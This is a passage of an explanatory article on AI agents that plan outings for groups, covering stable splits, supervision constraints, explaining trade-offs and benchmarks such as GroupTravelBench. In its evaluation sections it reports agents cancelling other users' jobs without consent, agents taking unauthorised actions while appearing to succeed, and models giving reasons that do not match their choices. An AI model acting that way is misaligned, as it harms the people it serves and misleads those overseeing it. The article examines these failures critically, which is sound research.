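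*NightSplitter* (Liu, Di Cosmo and colleagues, 2017) plans a film and dinner for a group that may split up during the evening. For example, two people could see a thriller while the others watch a comedy, and then everyone could eat together. The problem is NP-complete. NightSplitter uses either constraint programming, which rules out combinations that can't work, or simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. In tests, this was feasible even for big cities, with hundreds of users, hundreds of films and thousands of restaurants.

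Cheng and colleagues point to two sightseeing planners that let members separate for a while when their preferences differ: *Time apart while together*, by Liao, Zheng and Lin (2022), and Alatiyyah's ant colony method (2025). An agent could talk to the travellers and use one of these programs to search for a plan, but it would have to ask them about the company they want as well as the activities.

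### Whether anyone would rather leave

A plan with the highest group score can still fall apart because some of the people would rather do something else. A plan is stable if no person or sub-group would be better off going their own way. Whether the friends' joint plans are stable depends on how much they would miss each other:

| Joint plan | Who would rather leave | If $t$ is below |
|---|---|---|
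| Museum | Dev, to go climbing | 3 |
| Boat | Dev, to go climbing, and the others, to go to the museum | 2 |
| Garden | Ana, Ben and Chloe, to go to the museum | 4 |

The split is stable as long as $t$ is no higher than 2. Above that, all four would rather be on the boat.

If $t$ is between 1.5 and 3, the sum rule sends everyone to the museum although Dev would rather leave. Leaving would gain him $9-3t$ points, but the other three would lose $t$ each, so the total would fall. If $t$ is between 1.67 and 4, least misery keeps everyone in the garden although Ana, Ben and Chloe would rather go to the museum without Dev. The product rule's choice is stable here for every $t$, but that isn't true for every group. If ten people shared Ana's tastes and $t$ were 0.85, the product rule would keep Dev at the museum even though he would be slightly better off climbing alone.

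Checking for stability is easy in a small group. Six people can form only 63 sub-groups, and for each one the agent can work out whether some activity would make all its members better off than the plan does. If it finds such a sub-group, it should tell the whole group before booking anything. The friends might still stay together out of loyalty, but that would suggest they value company more than they said.

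Sometimes no way of splitting the group is stable. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want to rent a kayak that seats two. Ana would most like to share it with Ben, Ben with Chloe, and Chloe with Ana, but each would rather share with either of the others than stay on the shore. Whoever is left out can persuade one of the pair to switch partners. Searching longer won't solve this, but the agent can suggest that they take turns sitting out, switching every half hour.

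People may also care about the size of their sub-group. *Solving Woeginger's Hiking Problem* (2023) is about a workshop whose participants go on a hike in several groups. Each hiker gives a smallest and a largest acceptable group size. In 2013, Gerhard Woeginger asked how to find out efficiently whether some division suits everyone. Economists call this an anonymous hedonic game, because the hikers care how many people they walk with but not which people.

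Suppose Ana accepts groups of three or four, Ben accepts two to four, Chloe only three, and Dev one or two. Then Dev can walk alone and the other three together. If Dev instead accepts two to four, no division suits everybody. A group of four is too large for Chloe, two pairs are too small for Ana, and any other division leaves someone alone, which nobody accepts. *Solving Woeginger's Hiking Problem* also considers options for such cases, such as satisfying as many hikers as possible. Even when the group sizes suit everybody, the plan may not be stable, because a hiker who is content with a group of three may prefer different companions.

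### The same person alone every week

Splitting the group can be reasonable on any single Saturday but become a problem if it happens every week. If $t$ is 1, going separately gives the friends 8, 8, 8 and 7, and splitting is the best option under all three rules. If nothing changes, it will be the best option every week. After ten Saturdays, Ana, Ben and Chloe will have spent ten afternoons together, and Dev will have spent ten alone. The scores would still look almost equal, because the formula subtracts the same amount for Dev's tenth afternoon alone as for his first.

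It is better for the agent to ask Dev for his scores again from time to time than to add a constraint limiting each person to one solo afternoon a month. If his current scores are right, the limit would make him worse off, since climbing alone is worth 7 to him and the boat only 4. But if each friend's absence now bothers him by 2.5 points, climbing alone is worth only 2.5 to him, and he would rather be on the boat.

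### People who can't be left alone

Some people can't go off by themselves, whatever their scores are. Of the 650 tasks in GroupTravelBench, 176 involve a family with at least one child. Cheng and colleagues give children under eight no preferences, so a plan loses no points for anything that happens to them. Their nine checks for a valid plan limit preschoolers to activities that are physically reasonable for them, but none explicitly requires an adult to be with them.

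An agent should treat supervision as a hard constraint. Let $z_{i,g}$ be 1 if person $i$ is in sub-group $g$, and 0 otherwise. The agent can then require

$$z_{\text{child},g} \le z_{\text{mother},g} + z_{\text{father},g} \quad \text{for every sub-group } g,$$

so that the child is never in a sub-group without a parent. Even with this constraint, the search might give the child to the same parent every day, for instance because that parent's own wishes are worth slightly fewer points. The agent can prevent this by limiting how many half-days each parent is in charge. Grandparents can join the right-hand side if they and the parents agree.

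Similar constraints apply to a traveller with dementia, or to someone who doesn't speak the local language and is afraid of getting lost. They may even apply to Dev, since climbing with a rope normally requires a second person to hold it. Chloe dislikes climbing least, so suppose she goes with him while Ana and Ben visit the museum. Before subtracting for lost company, the scores are 9, 9, 3 and 10. Everyone is missing two friends, so the total is $31-8t$, and this split is best under the sum rule only if $t$ is below 0.375. It is never best under least misery, because Chloe would always be better off in the garden. The agent should find out whether the climbing wall has automatic ropes before it suggests that Dev go alone.

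## Explaining the trade-offs to each person

Suppose the friends use the default rule, which picks the activity with the highest total score among those that everyone scores at least 4, and the agent announces the boat. Dev scored the boat 4, the garden 5 and the climbing wall 10, so he may well want to know why the agent chose the boat.

When one person asks why an agent recommended a film, the answer can be about that person and the film, for example that they enjoyed the director's last one. The answer to Dev's question has to cover more than Dev and boats, because he is getting a worse afternoon so that three other people can have a better one. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) points out that a member of a group may not know what the system is aiming for, since that depends on what the others want. In the paper's example, Bob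 shares a taxi with Alice and is upset that she gets out first. He needs to hear about her journey to judge whether his own is fair, so the app could tell him that her stop is on his way and adds only 5 minutes to his ride, whereas dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers.

### What the agent could tell Dev

| What it explains | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule | "The boat has the highest total of the activities that all of you scored at least 4." |
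| The conflict | "Climbing is the only activity you scored above 5, and nobody else scored it above 3." |
| The alternative | "Climbing would give you 6 more points, but the others would lose 15 between them." |
| Fairness over time | "You gave up the most today, so your scores will count for more next Saturday." |

The sentence about the rule lets Dev check that the agent kept to the agreement, but it won't help if he thinks the agreement was unfair. The sentence about the conflict shows that no activity would have delighted everyone, but it doesn't explain why Dev is the one who loses out. The sentence about climbing is a contrastive explanation, which explains why the agent chose one plan over another by describing who would have been worse off under the alternative, and how. It is the most useful of the three to Dev because he can weigh his own loss against what the others would lose.

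The promise about next Saturday is honest only if the agent changes the weights. The agent should also tell the other members, because their scores will count for less. Felfernig and colleagues give an example of an explanation based on the past instead, in which a member's favourite criteria got more weight this time because earlier decisions had gone against that member. The group can check this kind of explanation against what happened, which it can't do with a promise.

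An agent could also give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people what they would have had to enter to get a different result. In a group, this can show people how to cheat. For example, Dev would learn that entering a 3 for the boat would have got him the garden. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023), Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues prefer contrastive explanations partly because these don't tell anyone what to do.

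### Wishes that don't fit together

With four activities, Dev can see the conflict in the table of scores. For a day with many stops, a planner has to work out which wishes clash. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so they conflict. Dropping the shopping wouldn't help, so it isn't part of the conflict.

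A minimal conflict is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, but that becomes possible if any one of them is dropped. A minimal correction is a set of wishes whose removal makes all the others possible together, and it includes no wish that the group could have kept. Every correction must contain at least one wish from each conflict. For example, the parent can cancel either the dinner or the match.

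Suppose the friends have five hours on another Saturday and want to stay together. Ana wants to see the museum (2 hours), Ben wants to take the boat (2 hours), Chloe wants to visit the garden (1 hour) and Dev wants to climb (3 hours). The museum, the boat and the garden take exactly five hours, not counting travel, so the agent plans those. Dev asks why they aren't going climbing.

Any two of the wishes fit into five hours, but climbing plus any two of the others takes at least six. So there are three minimal conflicts, each consisting of climbing and two other wishes. The minimal corrections are to drop climbing or to drop any two of the other three. The agent can tell Dev that if he goes climbing, two of his friends have to give up their wishes.

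An agent that looks for the correction with the fewest wishes will drop climbing, because climbing takes the longest. The count doesn't reflect how much each wish matters, so it is better for the agent to offer the group the corrections as a list of options than to pick one this way.

Dev might then ask why the wishes clash at all. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, answers this kind of question by loosening a constraint until the conflict disappears, and reporting the smallest change that is enough. For the friends, the constraint is time:

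| Time available | Minimal conflicts | What the group must drop so that Dev can climb |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Climbing with any two others | Two of the other three |
| 6 hours | Climbing, museum and boat | The museum or the boat |
| 7 hours | All four together | Any one of the other three |
| 8 hours | None | Nothing |

The more time the friends have, the more wishes it takes to cause a conflict. If they can meet an hour earlier, only one of them has to give way for Dev instead of two.

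Such an answer is useful only if someone can make the change. The friends may not have three more hours, but they might be willing to split up for a while. Dev could spend three hours climbing while the others visit the museum and the garden, which together take the same time. All four could then take the boat, and everyone's wish would fit into the original five hours.

Eifler's main example also involves a group, several teams of researchers who share a Mars rover. One team wants an image of some ice and another wants a sample of a rock, but the battery doesn't hold enough energy for both. If neither team gives way, the planner can work out that one more unit of energy would make both possible, as long as the teams give up several other measurements. The teams can then discuss whether to recharge the rover for longer instead of arguing about whose data matter more.

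Finding all the conflicts can take a lot of computing. Four wishes have only 15 combinations to test, but 19 wishes have more than 500,000, and each test may require a search for a plan. Some results make other tests unnecessary. If three wishes are impossible together, adding a fourth won't help. Whatever fits into five hours also fits into six, and Eifler's algorithms use this fact to carry results over from a tight constraint to a looser one.

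The list of conflicts can also get too long to read. Fouilhé and colleagues used one task with 19 goals that has 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. An agent has to leave most of these out, and if it only mentions corrections in which Dev gives up something he wants, he may think there are no others.

### Solving the problem again with the alternative

To give a contrastive explanation, the agent needs an alternative to compare with the plan. Zehtabi and colleagues find one by adding the person's wish to the integer program as a constraint and solving the program again. The new objective favors both a high group score and few changes to the original plan, and the designer decides which matters more.

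This decision can change the answer completely. Under the product rule, the friends' best plan was the boat on all three afternoons. Suppose Dev asks why they never go climbing, and the agent adds a constraint that they climb at least once.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: three boats | 21 | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| Fewest changes: two boats and climbing | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
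| Best group score: two museums and climbing | 19 | 20 | 21 | 12 |

If the agent makes as few changes to the plan as possible, Dev learns that he would gain 6 points and the others would lose 15 between them. If it looks for the best group score, he learns that Ana and Ben would lose a little and he would gain nothing. Both answers are correct, but the second makes climbing look pointless because it includes two afternoons at the museum, which Dev didn't ask for and which keep his total from rising.

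Zehtabi and colleagues note that fewer changes also make for a shorter explanation.

Eifler raises a more general objection to comparing a plan with a single alternative. The two plans may differ in ways unrelated to the wish, as the museums do here, whereas a minimal conflict holds for every possible plan. An agent can reduce this problem by showing Dev both alternatives.

More than 240 people judged such contrastive explanations in four domains. After reading them, people were more satisfied with the original solution and less inclined to complain about it. They also liked these explanations at least as much as those from earlier methods.

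### Whether conflict explanations help people plan

Eifler tested conflict explanations with people recruited online, at least 100 for each of three tasks. Participants chose errands for a family's afternoon, deliveries for two trucks or measurements for a Mars rover. Each goal was worth a certain number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total, but they couldn't achieve all the goals together. Only one of two groups could ask why a plan missed a goal or why no plan existed.

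When planning the family's afternoon, people who could ask questions did significantly better throughout. In the truck task, they did significantly better after about 15 minutes. In the rover task, they progressed faster at first, but the others caught up, and the difference wasn't significant for most of the session. The explanations helped least in the rover task, even though people probably needed them most there because it had by far the most conflicts.

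The comparison may also overstate the benefit of explanations. Eifler excluded 31 of the 139 people who could ask questions, including anyone who never asked one, but only 5 of the 92 who couldn't. Those who remained in the first group may have been more motivated. Still, 16% of the suggestions from people without explanations were requests for information about conflicts, so such explanations seem to meet a real need.

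Fouilhé and colleagues used a harder version of the family's afternoon to test whether a language model makes such explanations more useful. All 131 participants could get the same underlying information within 15 minutes. One group typed their own questions or clicked suggested ones, and a language model worded the answers. The other group chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from templates.

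| | Language model (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores wasn't significant, but people with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. Although they asked half as many questions, the system ran more checks for them in total, because a single question such as "Can I add any other goals?" could trigger a separate check for every remaining goal.

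In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. There was no such link with the templates. The questions may not have caused the higher scores, since keener participants may both ask more and plan better.

The model interpreted 91 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, but Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers it wrote were correct. Participants could have found an answer helpful even if it left out an important conflict.

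Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*, tested two changes to Eifler's system, with 30 people per group. One version replaced the list of conflicts with a diagram. Another didn't compute a sample plan for each selection of goals, a step that took 25 seconds on average. Neither change brought a consistent advantage. The only significant difference in scores was in one of the three tasks, where people who got sample plans did better.

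In all of these experiments, each participant planned alone with points the researchers had assigned. The results are some evidence that Dev would understand the trade-offs better if he could ask about conflicts. They are much weaker evidence that he would accept the boat, because no participant had to give anything up for someone else.

### Explanations of the rule

Studies of group recommendations come closer to Dev's situation, but most test explanations of the rule. In *Towards Social Choice-based Explanations in Group Recommender Systems*, Tran, Atas and colleagues (2019) tested which type of explanation best leads people to see a recommendation as fair, expect the group to agree on it and feel satisfied. Participants judged each rule together with its explanation, so a good rating could be due to either the rule or the explanation.

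*Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations* (Barile, Najafian and colleagues) sets out to separate the two effects in a preregistered study, one whose analysis is fixed in advance. In later experiments with restaurants, Barile and colleagues found no effect of the explanations on perceived fairness, consensus or satisfaction. *An Argumentative Framework for Generating Explainable Group Recommendations* (van Kuijk, Mahmoudi and colleagues) also describes the results in this field as conflicting.

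An explanation might still help people understand a recommendation, even if they don't like it any better. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025) tested this with 271 participants in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* The groups in the study were much like the four friends, with one of five members having different tastes from the rest. Participants got either no explanation, a sentence about the rule, or the sentence and a bar chart. They then had to predict the rule's choice for new groups, spot wrong recommendations and work out which change would alter the result.

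Participants answered 72% of these questions correctly on average, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. But people did better on the questions when the rule was least misery than when it was approval voting, and they felt they understood the sum rule better than approval voting.

Participants may have worked out the rule without the sentence, which would explain the null result. They could all see the full table of ratings and had practised on six examples of the rule's choices before the test. Dev, who sees only the agent's message and perhaps not the others' scores, has much less information.

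Questions about what would change the result were the hardest. People answered only about 53% of them correctly, whether or not they had an explanation. An agent shouldn't expect Dev to work out what would change his result from a description of the rule. It can compute the alternatives and show him the results.

The sentences also gave little detail. For least misery, participants read that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant. That can be false, because the rule picks the restaurant whose lowest rating from any member is highest, and that rating may still be only 2 out of 5. An agent that uses a fixed sentence for each rule should check that the sentence is true in each case.

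It may also matter who gives the explanation. Felfernig and colleagues describe a study of groups that had to set priorities for a software project. Members were more satisfied with the outcome when the person who had set up the decision explained it in their own words. Hearing from Ana why she would love to go on the boat may do more to satisfy Dev than any message from the agent.

### Whether a model's reasons match its choice

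An agent could skip the computation and ask a language model to choose a plan and give its reasons. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, tested four small open models this way. The researchers made up 1,500 groups of four people with random ratings for 25, 50 or 75 items. For each group, the model had to list the ten best items and explain how it had chosen them. They then compared each list with the one a standard rule would produce, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

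These are the results with 75 items, where a random list scored 0.41 against the sum rule's list:

| Model | Match with the sum rule | Explanations citing averages | Citing similarity | Citing diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.77 | 74% | 75% | 6% |
| Mistral | 0.74 | 78% | 1% | 64% |
| Gemma | 0.72 | 79% | 1% | 26% |
| Phi | 0.81 | 94% | 1% | 46% |

A model that had correctly averaged the ratings and listed the top ten would have scored 1, since averages and sums give the same order here. The models therefore either made arithmetic mistakes or did something other than what they described. With 25 items, Gemma's lists were closer to the most-pleasure rule than to the sum rule, but 74% of its explanations still cited averages.

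The claims about diversity are especially odd because the items had no descriptions, only numbers. Mistral cited diversity in 11% of its explanations when there were 25 items and in 64% when there were 75. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may actually have combined several criteria, which would partly explain why their lists matched the sum rule less well as the number of items grew. We can't tell from the experiment whether they did, because it compared only the lists and the explanations.

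Some explanations were too vague to be right or wrong, and would be no use to Dev. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it, for example by saying that the group liked the items.

Newer models are much better at arithmetic, so their choices probably match their stated rules more often. But when a model writes a choice and a reason together, the reason still may not be what led to the choice. If the agent applies the rule in code instead, it can record the scores, the constraints, the options removed and the group score of each remaining option. The code can then calculate what each person would gain or lose under any alternative, and the language model only has to put the result into words.

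Fouilhé and colleagues divide the work this way. An agent can add a check that every name and number in the message matches the record. The check would catch an invented reason more easily than a misleading omission. It wouldn't catch a wrong score in the record, so the message should tell Dev that the agent recorded a 4 for the boat, in case he meant something else.

### What an explanation gives away

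A precise explanation can reveal what other people told the agent. In a group of two, "the other person objected" identifies the objector, and a total score lets each person work out the other's score. If Ana scored an activity 9 and the agent reports a total of 12, she knows the other person scored it 3.

Totals reveal less in a group of four, but often more than people expect. If Dev hears that the museum got 28 points, he can subtract his own 1 and conclude that the others gave it 27 out of 30, so none of them scored it below 7. If Ana, Ben and Chloe compare their scores, they can work out Dev's exactly. A running total reveals even more, because anyone who sees it rise from 27 to 28 when Dev answers knows his score.

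When individual preferences are private, Felfernig and colleagues suggest explaining the choice at the level of the group, for example by saying that most members think an option is good. But this doesn't show how the agent treated each person, which Dev needs to know to judge whether the plan is fair. Their example of a "tactful" explanation is telling someone that their close friend Peter thinks the option is excellent. This may make the plan easier to accept, but Peter might have preferred to keep his opinion private.

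Kraus and colleagues raise the same problem with two teachers who share a classroom. Bob would rather not teach from 3 to 4 in the afternoon, but he has to because Alice can't teach after 2. They ask, without answering, whether the system should tell Bob this if he and Alice are friends, and whether it should if both are new to the school and don't know each other.

The agent can let Alice decide how it shares her wishes. When someone states a wish, the agent could ask whether it may mention the wish with their name, without their name or not at all. Dev's message can show all his own scores but only the total of the others' losses. If the agent can't give the real reason for a decision, it should say that the reason is private rather than make up a harmless one, such as that the museum is closed.

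### Winning people over or helping them object

Kraus and colleagues want explanations to increase people's satisfaction with a decision. They propose that a system generate several explanations and use machine learning to predict which one will most satisfy a particular person. In *Social Choice-based Explanations*, Tran, Atas and colleagues similarly describe persuading members to agree as one goal of explanations for groups.

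There is a good case for this. If Dev agreed to the rule and the agent has his scores right, he may have nothing to object to, and a considerate message could spare him some resentment.

Kraus and colleagues assume that the system gives only true explanations, and they list concealment among the ethical questions. But an agent can mislead Dev without saying anything false. It could tell him that the boat gives him four times as many points as the museum, or that the garden would give him one more point than the boat and each of the others two fewer. The comparison with the museum will probably please him more, so a system trained to maximise satisfaction would learn to use it and leave out the garden. Dev would then be less likely to raise his best objection, that the garden would raise the lowest score from 4 to 5.

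For the same reason, it isn't clear whether it's good that people in Zehtabi and colleagues' study wanted to complain less. The explanations may have cleared up mistaken complaints, or they may have talked people out of justified ones. Researchers could test this by including some plans with deliberate errors and checking whether people still complain about those.

The closest evidence comes from the questions in Waterschoot and Tintarev's study where people judged whether a recommendation was correct. They got 82% of these right without an explanation, 91% with a sentence and 84% with a sentence and a chart. A short explanation may therefore help people notice mistakes, but the explanations had no significant effect on the test as a whole.

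An agent can try to be both kind and informative by deciding what to say before deciding how to say it. It should give Dev the scores it recorded for him, the rule, and how climbing and the garden would each have affected him and the others. It can then choose the friendliest accurate wording. It should send the message before it books anything, because Dev's objection can't change the plan once the friends have paid for the boat.

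## Checking whether the group was well served

After the friends get back from the boat, somebody should check whether the agent planned well for them. GroupTravelBench measures how much a plan benefits the travellers, how evenly it treats them, and whether they could carry it out.

### Utility, fairness and validity

Group utility is the average individual score, less the penalty for splitting up. If traveller $i$ scores $u_i$, and the group of $N$ people divides into $K_e$ sub-groups at split $e$, then

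$$\text{utility} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i u_i - \sum_e (K_e - 1)\right).$$

Group fairness is the lowest individual score divided by the highest, as a percentage. Both measures use the travellers' wishes after any concessions.

A plan is valid if it passes nine automated checks. These cover journeys between and within cities, hotels, opening hours, costs, the order and overlap of activities, and who takes part, but not what the travellers want. A plan that takes someone to a temple they refuse to enter can still be valid, while leaving out one taxi ride makes a plan invalid however much the travellers like it.

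Cheng and colleagues published results in May 2026 for nine models, each of which attempted every task three times. The table shows six of the models. The judge's rating is a score out of 100 that a language model gives the conversation and the plan.

| Model | Utility | Fairness | Valid plans | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 54.2% | 8% | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 52.1% | 7% | 57.3 |
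| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 44.9% | 12% | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 48.1% | 1% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.20 | 48.6% | 1% | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.72 | 47.6% | 0% | 24.8 |

No model did better than 10.47 on utility, 54.2% on fairness or 12% on validity. Newer models would probably improve on all three.

The fairness scores are surprisingly close. Qwen3-30B often planned without asking anyone anything, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1, which had the longest conversations. Those conversations may have done little for fairness, but the fairness measure also has problems.

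### Larger groups

Fairness fell from about 75% in groups of two to about 35% in groups of six, while utility rose. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models can raise total utility by "satisfying the vocal majority" but fail to spread the benefits when more people have a say. This is plausible, since the same thing happens to Dev at the museum.

But the larger groups also had longer trips. Of the 200 easy tasks, 144 last two or three days, and none involves six people. The hard tasks all have five or six people, at least two cities and at least four days. Cheng and colleagues say utility rose because longer trips have more room for things people want. So the rise in utility isn't evidence that the agents sacrificed a minority to please the rest.

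The fairness ratio also tends to fall in larger groups for a statistical reason. With more people, the lowest score is likely to be lower and the highest score higher. Suppose each traveller's score is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15, whatever the size of the group. The ratio then averages about 73% for two people and 48% for six, even though each traveller's expected score is the same. The fall in the benchmark is larger than this, but some of it probably has the same cause. A better test would keep the trip the same, add travellers one at a time and check whether the original travellers' scores go down.

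Other benchmarks also suggest that larger groups are harder to serve. In Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues varied the number of people in a meeting from 2 to 20. Larger groups succeeded less often and needed more turns. *μ-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents shared by several people, found that group size was the most consistent source of difficulty. Realistic speech problems such as hesitations mattered much less for most of the capable systems. But these results measure task completion, so they don't show whether agents treat people more unfairly in larger groups.

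### Missing taxi rides

Most of the errors that made plans invalid had nothing to do with fairness. For each of four models, the program counted 25,000 to 74,000 missing local journeys and 6,000 to 33,000 journeys that started from the wrong place. Other errors, such as visiting a museum outside its opening hours, were 5 to 50 times rarer.

These figures count errors, and one plan can contain dozens, so they don't show how many plans would have passed if the agent had added the missing journeys. The validity figure is also low partly because a plan must pass every check. If a plan had an 80% chance of passing each of the nine checks, independently of the others, it would pass them all only 13% of the time.

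Real travellers can usually find a taxi themselves, and a program could easily spot missing journeys for the agent to add. But journeys take time, and adding them may leave too little time for some of the sights. The utility formula gives full points for visits in invalid plans, and 92% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans failed at least one check, so its utility of 10.47 may be too high.

### Problems with the fairness ratio

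The benchmark gave the agents no instruction to be fair. Their instructions included the line "Your goal is to maximize the total score", and the prompt for the final plan repeated this goal. An agent that followed these instructions perfectly would send the four friends to the museum, where the fairness ratio is only 11%. The low fairness figures therefore partly reflect this goal. Running the same tasks with an instruction to protect the worst-off traveller would show how much of the unfairness remains.

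The ratio can also be a poor guide to how well a plan treats people. This table compares it with the Jain index, another measure of evenness, for the four friends' activities and for an afternoon at a bus stop.

| Activity | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev | Average score | Fairness ratio | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7 | 11% | 0.80 |
| Boat | 7, 7, 7, 4 | 6.25 | 57% | 0.96 |
| Garden | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 100% | 1 |
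| Climbing | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 4 | 10% | 0.56 |
| Bus stop | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The bus stop gets a perfect ratio because everyone is equally miserable. The museum and climbing get almost the same ratio, although the museum is bad for one person and climbing for three, because the ratio ignores everyone between the lowest and the highest score. The Jain index uses all the scores:

$$\text{Jain index} = \frac{(u_1 + \dots + u_N)^2}{N\,(u_1^2 + \dots + u_N^2)}.$$

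An evenness measure separates the museum from climbing, but it also gives the bus stop a perfect score. It is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how well off people are, such as the lowest individual score.

Scores in GroupTravelBench can also be negative, because a plan loses points for including things that travellers dislike. If the lowest score is −2 and the highest is 10, the ratio of lowest to highest is −20%. If the lowest is −10 and the highest is −2, the ratio is 500%, even though everybody has a bad trip. If the highest score is 0, the ratio is undefined. Unless evaluators treat such cases separately, the ratios can badly distort an average. For example, nine trips at 50% and one at 500% average 95%.

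A plan can score as unfair even when it gives all the travellers everything they want. Suppose one traveller insists on five things and another on ten, and the plan includes them all. The first traveller gets 10 points and the second gets 20, so the ratio is 50%. An average of 54% may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it seems. Dividing each traveller's score by the highest score that person could have had would solve this problem.

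### A score with nothing to compare it with

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many possible itineraries to find the best one. Without knowing the best possible utility, it is hard to tell whether 10.47 is good. The benchmark can therefore rank models, but it can't show how much they could improve.

Smaller problems don't have this limitation. For the meetings in Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues divide the utility an agent achieves by the most it could have achieved. When everyone stated their availability at the start, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 found a time that suited all the required participants in 66% of cases and achieved 81% of the possible utility. In some of the cases where it failed, it must therefore have chosen a time that suited part of the group.

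*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) also compares agents with the best possible result. In one of its tests, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent working for all of them achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, the figures fell to 30% and 12%.

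Paliskara and colleagues also used the Jain index, and calculated it for the best plan as well as the agent's. This comparison is useful because the best plan may also favour some people over others, so an agent whose plan is equally uneven may just be making good use of a small budget.

A high group score can also hide bad behaviour. In the teams with separate agents, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an evaluator who looked only at the score would have preferred them. *μ-Bench* similarly found that an agent can appear to succeed at a task while taking unauthorised actions.

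A more direct check is whether the final plan respects one member's request. Paliskara and colleagues tested this with shared food orders and lodging bookings in which one member asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. A single shared agent respected the request about twice as often as teams of separate agents did.

### How far to trust the judge and the simulated travellers

In GroupTravelBench, a language model rates five aspects of each conversation and plan from 1 to 5: whether the agent made things up, how it used its tools, how it talked to people, how it handled conflicts, and whether the plan is practical for people, for example by leaving time for meals. A high rating doesn't guarantee a good plan. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest rating of the nine models but only the fifth-highest utility.

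To test the judge, three people rated 100 of the conversations in the same way. The judge's ratings differed from an individual person's by 0.77 points on average, and each person's differed from the median of the three by 0.62. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the judge adds little to the existing disagreement between people.

Those two figures aren't directly comparable. The median of three ratings is always one of the three, so at least one person's difference from it is zero. For any three ratings, the average difference between two people is exactly twice the average difference from the median. Two people therefore differed by about 1.24 points on average, so the judge was closer to a typical person than two people were to each other. This is partly because people disagreed so much. On a five-point scale, a judge that always gave middling ratings might also stay fairly close to everyone.

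These raters didn't go on the trips, and the travellers are language models. The benchmark calculates the travellers' scores from the wishes on their forms, so it can't show whether anyone would have enjoyed the holiday.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. They also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated how well agents did on hard tasks and overestimated how well they did on moderately difficult ones.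 Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

Both comparisons used tasks with a single user, so it is unclear how well the results apply to groups. GroupTravelBench's travellers are less forthcoming than typical simulated users, because their instructions forbid them to volunteer most of their wishes. They also can't object to the finished plan, because the conversation ends when the agent delivers it. A real group would probably notice some mistakes and send the plan back.

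Evaluators therefore need to ask real people, ideally with separate questions about fairness and satisfaction, as Waterschoot and colleagues did. The four friends could rate the plan's fairness before they leave and their enjoyment afterwards. If Dev finds the boat fair but doesn't enjoy it, the agent may have followed the agreed rule and still need to plan something different next time.

### Following a stated order of authority

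Muses-Bench tests how well agents handle conflicting instructions, but under rules that settle each conflict in advance. In one example, a chief executive wants to halt the development of a new model, and an engineer wants to continue it. The agent has to follow the more senior person. A program then checks how many of the applicable requirements the reply meets, such as a word limit. These are results from 2026:

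| Model | Compatible instructions | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 86% | 62% |

The conflict may not explain the whole drop. In a control experiment with four models, Yang and colleagues removed the other users and gave the agent only the instructions of a person with the highest authority. Accuracy rose by 6 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 11 for Qwen3-30B, so the other people's instructions had probably been lowering it. But accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 points for Claude-Sonnet-4.5. For those two models, the instructions in the conflicting cases may themselves have been harder to follow.

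In another experiment, the people with the most junior job titles had the most authority, and the agent's instructions were to ignore titles. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models did about as well as before. A planning agent with the same weakness might defer to a grandfather or a manager even if the group had decided to count everyone equally.

None of the four friends has authority over the others, so an agent could get a perfect score on this test and still send Dev to the museum every Saturday.

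### A checklist for a real planner

Someone checking a planning agent that real groups use could start with these tests:

1. Read each person's recorded wishes back to them. Even the best model in GroupTravelBench missed more than a third of the travellers' wishes.
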